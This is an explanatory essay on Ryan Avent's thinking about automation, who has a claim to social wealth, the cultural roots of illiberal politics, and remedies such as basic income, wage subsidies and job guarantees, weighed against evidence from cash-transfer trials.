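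Some evidence supports an economic cause. The political economists Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that British regions facing more competition from Chinese imports voted more heavily to leave the European Union. But the political scientist Diana Mutz found that changes in Americans' own finances explained little about who switched to Trump in 2016, while worries about their group's status explained more. Sanders appealed to many of the same economic grievances with a program of taxing the rich, so weak bargaining power may make people angry without determining whom they blame.

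Status could connect the economic and cultural explanations. Malesic describes a stock market game in which the psychologist Keith Payne led some players to believe they ranked above the others. Those players wanted less redistribution and tighter limits on voting than players who believed they ranked below. Workers in rich countries can be in both positions at once, since they are poor compared with the billionaires at home and rich compared with most would-be immigrants. Payne's research also implies that closing the border would not make them feel much better off, because they would still be poor compared with the billionaires.

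### Being human as the qualification

Avent says people habitually answer that society should be shared with "those who are like us." He objects that people can always find some trait that turns a neighbor into an outsider. For him, to be like us is to be human. He writes that someone born in a Dhaka slum is "every bit the rightful heir" to the wealth of productive societies as someone born rich in Palo Alto.

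He thinks members of a society have a responsibility to make it robust enough to admit as many people as possible, but he doesn't conclude that countries should open their borders at once. He writes that no society can be expected to do so while all the others stay closed, and that potential migrants far outnumber the people in rich countries. He also worries about damaging institutions that nobody fully understands. On this view, a country may take its time in meeting everyone's claim to a share of social wealth.

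Philosophers disagree about whether the claim exists. Freiman (2017), in *The Fuzzy Borders of "Benign Nationalism"*, asks what could justify putting compatriots first, the question Avent's view raises for nationalists. Eric Kaufmann, a political scientist writing in Cato Unbound (2021), lists several answers. Michael Walzer holds that communities can't exist without boundaries, and Christopher Wellman treats nations as free associations that may choose their members. Wellman's comparison is weaker than it looks, because most people join a nation by birth, and being turned away from a rich country is a far greater loss than being turned away from a club.

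The objection from solidarity is more serious for Avent's position. In *Membership without Social Citizenship*, Bloemraad, Kymlicka and colleagues (2019) distinguish humanitarian concern, which people can feel for anyone suffering, from the solidarity that members of a society feel for each other. Humanitarian concern supports famine relief, or emergency care for a tourist who falls ill. Welfare states require much more, and they have historically relied on solidarity among people who share a country's burdens and expect to go on doing so. Being human is not enough to make a claim on that solidarity, which also requires having made a life in the country and taken part in its common institutions.

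Avent's own idea of social capital supports this objection. If norms are valuable only when enough people in a group hold them, a productive society needs members who have learned them. Membership then helps produce the wealth, so membership can't be wholly arbitrary.

But solidarity doesn't have to depend on ancestry. Bloemraad and colleagues call the evidence that diversity erodes support for redistribution very mixed. In the surveys they cite, the share of Britons who thought the government should provide a decent standard of living for the unemployed fell from 86 percent in 1985 to 60 percent in 2016. In the United States it rose from 50 to 57 percent. Both countries took in many immigrants in those years, so immigration can't explain both trends by itself. Bloemraad and colleagues want societies to recognize more ways of belonging and contributing. This would give immigrants a full claim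 on social wealth once they have settled, but very little to the person who stays in Dhaka.

Avent admitted to Social Europe that his book does not solve the problem, and said that societies would find an answer only through a long debate among different groups. The book ends by urging readers to be as generous as they can, but it does not explain why people with a selfish reason to exclude others would choose to be generous.

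### From material want to lost belief

By 2026 he was giving that question much more attention. In the newsletter post that Jonathan Conway Literary Agency republished, he calls the rise of illiberal politics the gravest crisis liberalism has faced since the first half of the twentieth century. He traces it to the "desocialization" of large parts of the population, meaning the loss of ties and shared purposes, and says cynical and morally apathetic elites have made it far more dangerous. He says it is "not a crisis of material desperation," because people in the 1930s lived much closer to hunger. In his view, a bit of economic redistribution would not be enough to end it.

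*In Good Faith* attributes much of this loss to what Avent calls the Modern Faith, the belief that well-designed systems and incentives keep a society working regardless of its members' morals. The Gospel Coalition's review quotes his shorter definition, "a supreme confidence in correct systems." Avent objects that a system consists of what people do, so a constitution can't protect a democracy if officials stop feeling bound by it.

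Avent told Brink Lindsey, a scholar at the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that Adam Smith and other early economists took moral obligations for granted. Later economists left them out of their models, Avent said, and people gradually came to feel that pursuing their own interests was all that anyone could ask of them. Lindsey illustrated the process with Milton Friedman's view that a company's only responsibility is to make profits within the rules. A manager who accepts this may lobby for easier rules, then treat fines for breaking them as a cost of doing business. Avent thinks people changed their idea of what was acceptable because they saw others behaving this way, not because everyone had read Friedman.

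His treatment of housing shows how his emphasis has shifted. In 2016 he mostly explained why residents gain by keeping newcomers out. In The Overhead Wire's *(Unedited) Podcast Transcript 581*, from June 2026, he says it is unethical to file endless lawsuits against projects that would greatly improve other people's lives. He still wants practical reforms, but he expects that until more people think it right to sacrifice for the common good, opponents will find new ways to block construction.

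Lindsey doubted that ordinary people hold the Modern Faith. He thought it was common among policy elites, who think about society as a system, but that most people don't think so abstractly. In his view, their sense of responsibility in face-to-face life has withered. Spouses once worked together to produce what the family lived on, and neighbors helped in bad times. People now buy much of that help or get it from the government, so they have less practical need for the relationships in which they learned to think morally.

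Avent called this a good pushback but replied that elites matter because they run the media and other institutions through which people encounter values. He conceded that the book has little on particular mechanisms and "probably over-represents itself as the monocausal explanation." He also wondered whether unrestrained capitalism had eroded the relationships Lindsey described, which would make economic causes relevant again.

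Jonathan Rauch, reviewing the book for The UnPopulist in *Liberal Societies Need Grand Stories About Themselves*, lists many other plausible causes, including disappointing growth, mass migration and social media. He also faults Avent for ignoring much research on politics and happiness. Their disagreement is part of a wider one that Lindsey (2026) describes in *Responding to the crisis of liberalism, Jonathan Rauch*. Some liberals think extremism is a misguided response to real and neglected problems, while others think liberals have mainly lost their nerve. Avent belongs to the first group.

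National comparisons give mixed evidence. The Sweden Democrats, a nationalist party, won about a fifth of the vote in 2022 despite Sweden having one of the world's most generous welfare states, which supports Avent's view that redistribution is not enough. But Poland, one of Europe's most religious countries, elected a nationalist government in 2015. Although Avent uses "faith" to mean more than religion, Poland's example suggests that a strong shared story can strengthen nationalism as well as restrain it.

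In his 2026 book, Avent adds to his economics and revises his explanation of politics. He has not repudiated *The Wealth of Humans*, and told The Overhead Wire that it was "a little before its time" and that he rather wished it were coming out now. The two accounts are partly compatible, since people can lose bargaining power and status without going hungry. But in 2016 he presented the backlash largely as a fight over who gets a share of wealth, and he now thinks a fairer division would leave much of the problem unsolved.

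He has no solution to either the old problem or the new one. He thinks societies need a story that makes people feel responsible for each other, but he told The Overhead Wire that he doesn't have one. He wants the story to include everyone and to avoid telling a lot of people that they are wrong. Avoiding that is difficult, because he can't ask people to make sacrifices without rejecting some of the ways they now live.

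## What would Avent do about it, and where does basic income fit?

When Social Europe asked Avent what he would do first as a policymaker, he chose bigger wage subsidies and stronger demand for workers, followed by much more public investment. A basic income is a regular cash payment to every member of a society, with no work requirement or means test. Avent has called it the logical end point of the changes he describes, but he would put it off, mainly because of what jobs give people besides money.

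### What jobs do

He told Social Europe that jobs play several roles. They get things made and distribute purchasing power, since most people can buy what the economy produces only because someone pays them to work. They also structure people's days and give them meaning, identity and a sense of agency. And they act as a kind of social currency, showing others that a worker contributes and so has a place in society.

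Cash can replace the purchasing power of lost wages. If a warehouse worker earning $24,000 a year lost her job to a machine and the government sent her $24,000 a year, she could pay the same bills. But she would have no work to go to, and the neighbors whose taxes paid for the check might not think she had earned it. Avent doubted that any society would be content with that arrangement any time soon.

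His book cites grim evidence about people without work. According to Fox, people who have extra free time because of weak job markets tend to spend it sleeping or watching television. Bedell mentions the book's figures on addiction and suicide in *After work* (2017), an interview for the think tank Centre for London. But these people have usually lost income as well as work, and they live among people who expect healthy adults to have jobs. We therefore can't infer from their troubles how people would live if hardly anyone needed a job.

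Avent told Bedell he thinks people could live well without the market determining what they do, but not if they grew up believing that a person's value depends on having a job. He pointed to retirees, many of whom take courses, learn new skills or start small businesses. Retirees are a favorable case, though, because most people think they earned their pensions by working for decades.

The economist Betsey Stevenson doubts that work gives most Americans much meaning. She told the University of Michigan's Ford School that people in richer countries tend to report less sense of purpose, and that connections to other people matter more. Comparisons between countries are weak evidence of how being laid off affects someone in a rich country, and many people make those connections at work. Still, a bad job may provide little of what Avent wants to preserve.

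### The remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Gives everyone money, working or not | Needs high taxes and replaces only the pay |
| Wage subsidy | Tops up low pay | Employers may pay less and keep part of it |
| Job guarantee | Offers a paid job to anyone who wants one | Someone has to find useful work for them all |
| Higher minimum wage | Makes employers pay more | Makes machines a better buy |
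| Stronger unions | Let workers bargain together | May shut outsiders out |
| Free public services | Reduce what a household must buy | Need taxes and a lot of labor |
| Capital grant at birth | Gives everyone some property | Takes decades to help |
| Public investment | Creates jobs and raises future output | Buys time more than it solves the problem |
| Tighter labor markets | Make employers compete for workers | Encourage automation |

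Avent's theory of automation implies that it matters who pays for a raise. The warehouse in the earlier example pays $12 an hour for work that machines could do for the equivalent of $15. A minimum wage of $14 would give the workers $2 more an hour and still leave them cheaper than the machines, but a minimum of $16 would make them more expensive.

With a wage subsidy of $4 an hour, the workers would take home $16 while the firm still paid $12. That protects their jobs, but it also removes a reason to automate, so productivity may stay low. And because the subsidy makes the job more attractive, the firm might find enough applicants at $11. Taxpayers would then spend $4 to raise the workers' income by $3.

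Avent is also interested in using subsidies to reduce working hours. He told Kingsley that a better society might let people work less at bad jobs and make up the lost pay. At $12 an hour, a 40-hour week pays $480, and with the $4 hourly subsidy, a worker would earn the same in 30 hours. If the firm still needs the other ten hours, it has to hire someone else, which would absorb some of the surplus labor.

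A job guarantee, a public promise of a paid job to anyone who wants one, could provide structure and social standing as well as pay. It would also let workers turn down any worse private job. Avent's interviewer at Social Europe favored a guarantee because local communities could decide what work was worth paying for, such as care for the elderly or the arts. As an example, Avent said a government could use tax money to employ willing cooks for people who can't cook for themselves, instead of subsidizing robot kitchens.

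Not every guaranteed job would be so obviously useful. When Kingsley asked whether governments would have to invent work, Avent replied that the economy may already be doing so, as when someone has to work as the third greeter at a Walmart to afford food. A job that everyone knows is pointless would fill the day but might not earn the worker much respect.

Unions appeal to Avent because they raise pay at the employer's expense and have worked before. He told Bedell that something like the labor movement will have to happen again. But a union that covers only part of the workforce can win higher pay for its members by keeping other people out of those jobs. He thinks the old model can work mainly where unions cover nearly everyone, as in the Nordic countries. He was also impressed that German unions bargained to share work, so that firms cut hours instead of staff. Elsewhere he wondered whether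 it was too late for workers to organize, since firms can now use technology to displace them just as they begin to do so.

Free public services help people whatever they earn, and voters already accept many of them. But schools and hospitals are expensive because they need a lot of workers. Avent told Bedell that computers could make basic medical diagnosis cheaper, which would help patients but eliminate some of the jobs that displaced workers might hope to get.

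A capital grant at birth would give people a share of the income that goes to owners. At 5 percent growth a year, $10,000 invested for a newborn would be worth about $24,000 on the child's eighteenth birthday. With about 3.6 million births a year in the United States, the grants would cost about $36 billion annually. That is cheap for a social program, but it would not help a truck driver who is 45 today. In 2025 the United States adopted a small version, with $1,000 for each citizen born from 2025 through 2028.

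Avent's priorities were modest. He told Social Europe that tight labor markets could solve many problems, and he wanted governments to pay for infrastructure, basic research and industries that create good jobs. He told Bedell that this would not deprive private firms of capital, because the rich were saving so much, and that new infrastructure would attract private investment. He admitted that these policies might only "kick the can down the road a bit."

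Avent's own theory implies that tight labor markets would eventually bring more automation. That isn't necessarily an argument against them, because automation would also raise output and leave more to share. But a government that followed his advice would need a plan for the workers who lost their jobs to automation.

### What a basic income would cost

Avent warned Social Europe that a generous payment to everyone would require a lot of tax, and that high taxes could drive mobile capital out of the system. A rough estimate, which is not his, shows the scale. Some American tax scholars have proposed paying $6,000 a year to every citizen and lawful permanent resident, including children. About 320 million people would qualify, so the payments would cost roughly $1.9 trillion a year, or about 37 percent of the $5.2 trillion the federal government collected in the 2025 fiscal year. Few people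 could live on $500 a month, and doubling the payment would raise the cost to about $3.8 trillion, or 74 percent of revenue.

These figures exaggerate the burden, because most people would fund some or all of their own payment through taxes. A 12 percent surtax on $16 trillion of income would raise the $1.9 trillion. A single adult earning $50,000 would then pay $6,000 and get $6,000 back. Someone earning $20,000 would come out $3,600 ahead, while someone earning $100,000 would lose a net $6,000. The government could also save money by cutting existing benefits, but the people who depend on them would then gain less.

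Even so, the tax rate is a real drawback. The surtax would take 12 cents of every extra dollar people earned, on top of the taxes they already pay, and a payment of $12,000 would require 24 cents. How much money would leave depends on what the government taxes. Stevenson would tax human workers less and capital such as AI more. That fits Avent's view of who is gaining, but capital is also what he worries would leave.

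Avent told Bedell that much of a successful city's wealth ends up in house prices, so anyone lucky enough to buy in central London in 1980 has received a great deal of wealth that other people created. He would collect more of this windfall by taxing land, which can't be moved elsewhere, or reduce it by building more homes. He also suggested taxing Google more, on the grounds that the data people provide when using its services is arguably a public resource.

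### Later, but not never

In September 2016 Avent presented a basic income as a distant destination. In his Guardian essay *A world without work is coming* (Avent, 2016), he invited readers to imagine everyone having a lottery winner's freedom. Four days later, Kingsley published the interview in which Avent called a basic income "probably the logical end point." He expected countries to get there indirectly, by first providing more free services and wage subsidies. He thought they would probably require recipients to do some work or volunteering, in which case the payment would not strictly be a basic income.

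Avent explained to Kingsley why even a small basic income would be a radical change. Under social insurance, people pay in while they work and draw benefits when they are old or fall on hard times. A basic income cuts the link between benefits and work and allows permanent one-way transfers from people the economy needs to people it doesn't.

In Bedell's interview, published in May 2017, Avent again called basic income the logical end point, but said people would accept it only after a much deeper crisis of work. He imagined 30 to 40 percent of the population paying heavy taxes to support everyone else. In Social Europe's interview, published that August, he expected a job guarantee combined with wage subsidies "for the next few decades," until technology perhaps made that model unworkable.

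Avent seems to have held both views at once. Subsidies and guaranteed jobs would come first, and a basic income would follow if those measures stopped working. The order in which the interviews were published suggests that he was losing enthusiasm for a basic income, but the Social Europe interview probably took place in 2016. The interviewer mentioned talking to the economist Tony Atkinson two weeks earlier, and Atkinson died on January 1, 2017.

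By 2021 he had become more pessimistic about the politics. In *Revenge of the robots*, Avent wrote that Washington was clearly not about to enact a basic income and that many Democrats would oppose one. Yet he thought people might come to wish they had it. If expensive labor set off a wave of automation, he reasoned, displaced workers would need the income, and if spending sagged instead, people would remember that giving them money had produced the boom.

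The second reason is new and doesn't depend on automation. But it is a better argument for sending people money in a slump than for paying them permanently. The pandemic payments were temporary, and the government borrowed to make them. A permanent payment financed by taxes would move spending power from some people to others, so it would raise total spending by less.

He also used the essay to challenge people who complain when workers resist new machines. He asked what they would offer those workers in exchange for their jobs. A basic income is one possible answer, but it would have to be large enough to make losing a job tolerable.

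### Can money make up for a lost job?

In *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can’t Heal* (2026), Mounk interviewed the MIT economist David Autor, who thinks money can't fully make up for losing a job. Autor is known for his research on the "China shock," the surge of Chinese imports after 2001. About 4 million American manufacturing jobs disappeared in seven years, a significant share of them because of that competition. The losses fell on particular towns, where men without degrees could find no comparable work. Autor said, "You cannot give someone back their injured self-esteem by writing them a check." He thinks people would much rather have unions, minimum wages and well-paid jobs than compensation for losing them.

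He cited research by his colleague Amy Finkelstein, who found that manufacturing job losses in this period and after the North American free trade agreement went along with higher death rates among men below retirement age, while job losses outside manufacturing did not. This is strong evidence that losing certain jobs does serious harm, but it doesn't show whether money could have reduced the harm, because American workers received so little of it. It also raises a problem for job guarantees, because if the damage came from losing a steady, well-paid career, a public job near the minimum wage might not repair it either.

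Autor thinks better policies could have left displaced workers better off, though not made them whole. He favors wage insurance, which covers part of the gap between a worker's old wage and the lower wage of a new job. If it paid half the difference, a worker who went from $30 an hour to $18 would receive another $6 an hour. Like Avent's wage subsidies, it rewards people for working. Autor would also have slowed the change, because a labor market can absorb a shock spread over ten years that would overwhelm it in one.

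Trials of cash payments address the narrower question of whether people who get money stop working. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, studied a program in two American states that randomly chose 1,000 low-income people to receive $1,000 a month for three years. Another 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison. The larger payments led people to work one to two hours less a week, and Vivalt and colleagues found no other productive activity that seemed to make up for it. Recipients reported greater well-being in the first year, but after that they were no happier than the comparison group.

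A German trial had different results. In *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (2025), Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues found that €1,200 a month for three years had no effect on whether people had jobs. A few more recipients may have moved to part-time work, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. If that shift was real, the government would lose revenue equal to about 7.5 percent of the transfer, or €90 a month per person. Only 122 people received the money, according to DIW Berlin, which helped run the trial, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect on work. The project also reported better mental health among recipients.

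Reviews of the American pilots don't find that recipients generally stop working. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) counted at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. In the 30 randomized trials with published results on employment, the payments raised the share of people with jobs by an average of 0.8 percentage points. In its memo *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), Economic Security Project, which campaigns for such payments, goes further and concludes that cash strengthens employment. But the memo combines randomized trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts. Many pilots ran during the recovery from the pandemic, when people were finding jobs anyway, so simply comparing employment before and after the payments would overstate their effect.

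None of these trials can settle Avent's question. They gave money to a small number of people for a limited time, without raising anyone's taxes to pay for it. They also weren't designed to compensate people for losing a career. The German recipients mostly kept working, so their better mental health shows what money can add to a job but is weak evidence about whether money can replace one.

Economists usually count a fall in work as a drawback of cash payments. In Avent's theory it could also be a benefit, because fewer people competing for jobs would push up pay. A thousand recipients spread across two states are far too few to raise wages this way. A national program might, but only if the payments were large enough to live on for a while, which is also when the program would be most expensive.

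### Why reform comes late

Avent thought the debate over taxes and basic income was premature. He told Bedell that two things had to happen first. People had to change their minds about who deserves help and what government is for, and the groups technology was harming had to organize. He told Social Europe that safety nets nearly always lag behind the economy, because a problem has to last long enough to create powerful interest groups before anyone fixes it.

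His model is the Industrial Revolution, when political reform came decades after the technology. James Watt's steam engine was in commercial use by 1776, but Parliament legalized trade unions only in 1824, gave many urban workingmen the vote in 1867, and passed old-age pensions in 1908, eight years after the founding of what became the Labour Party. Avent told Bedell that someone living in 1850 would have been right to be optimistic about industrial technology in the long run, but might not have lived to benefit from it.

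Reform is sometimes faster. In the 1880s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced health insurance and pensions, partly to win workers away from a socialist movement that he was also suppressing. In April 1970 the US House of Representatives passed a guaranteed minimum income for families with children, although the bill died in the Senate. Congress approved pandemic relief within weeks. These cases fit Avent's expectation that change will come in response to a crisis. They suggest that a frightened government can act quickly, but it is harder to make the change last.

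A more worrying weakness of the historical parallel is that nineteenth-century workers could force change partly by striking, a threat that automation weakens. Today's workers can still vote, and in a country where 30 to 40 percent of people pay for everyone else, most people would gain from a basic income. But people don't vote only for whatever pays them most. The American Conservative notes Avent's observation that populists seem to want good jobs rather than handouts.

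American experience since then supports his caution. Smith (2026), in *Elon Musk Has a Point on the AI Economy*, reports that a pilot for just over 100 residents of Stockton, California, inspired cities in 35 states to try cash payments. Republicans then tried to ban such programs, and Smith describes the movement as on life support. Even if people agreed to pay everyone, they would still have to decide who counts as everyone. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) points out that a residency rule for a basic income or job guarantee could exclude more people than the work-history rules of older programs.

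### Why redistribution may not mend politics

Avent used to think that any serious answer to a social problem involved changing incentives. He told Lindsey that for most of his career he regarded people who talked about culture as unserious, but that he began to find his own approach inadequate around 2016 and more so after 2020. In the newsletter post republished by Jonathan Conway Literary Agency, he writes that a good liberal society gives people room to satisfy their preferences and build their own lives, but that many of them also need a shared purpose. By that standard a basic income is incomplete, because it gives people the means to pursue their own ends but requires nothing of them in return.

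Avent still sees a role for policy. He told The Overhead Wire that two centuries of patient reform had made cities livable, given workers basic rights and ended much of the worst poverty, and that tearing the system down would cause enormous suffering. But reforms depend on people being willing to bear some of the cost, for instance by paying a little more tax for better infrastructure. In 2017 he had already said that attitudes must change before large-scale redistribution could happen. A basic income would require millions of taxpayers to support strangers year after year, and Avent now doubts that economic policy alone can make them willing.
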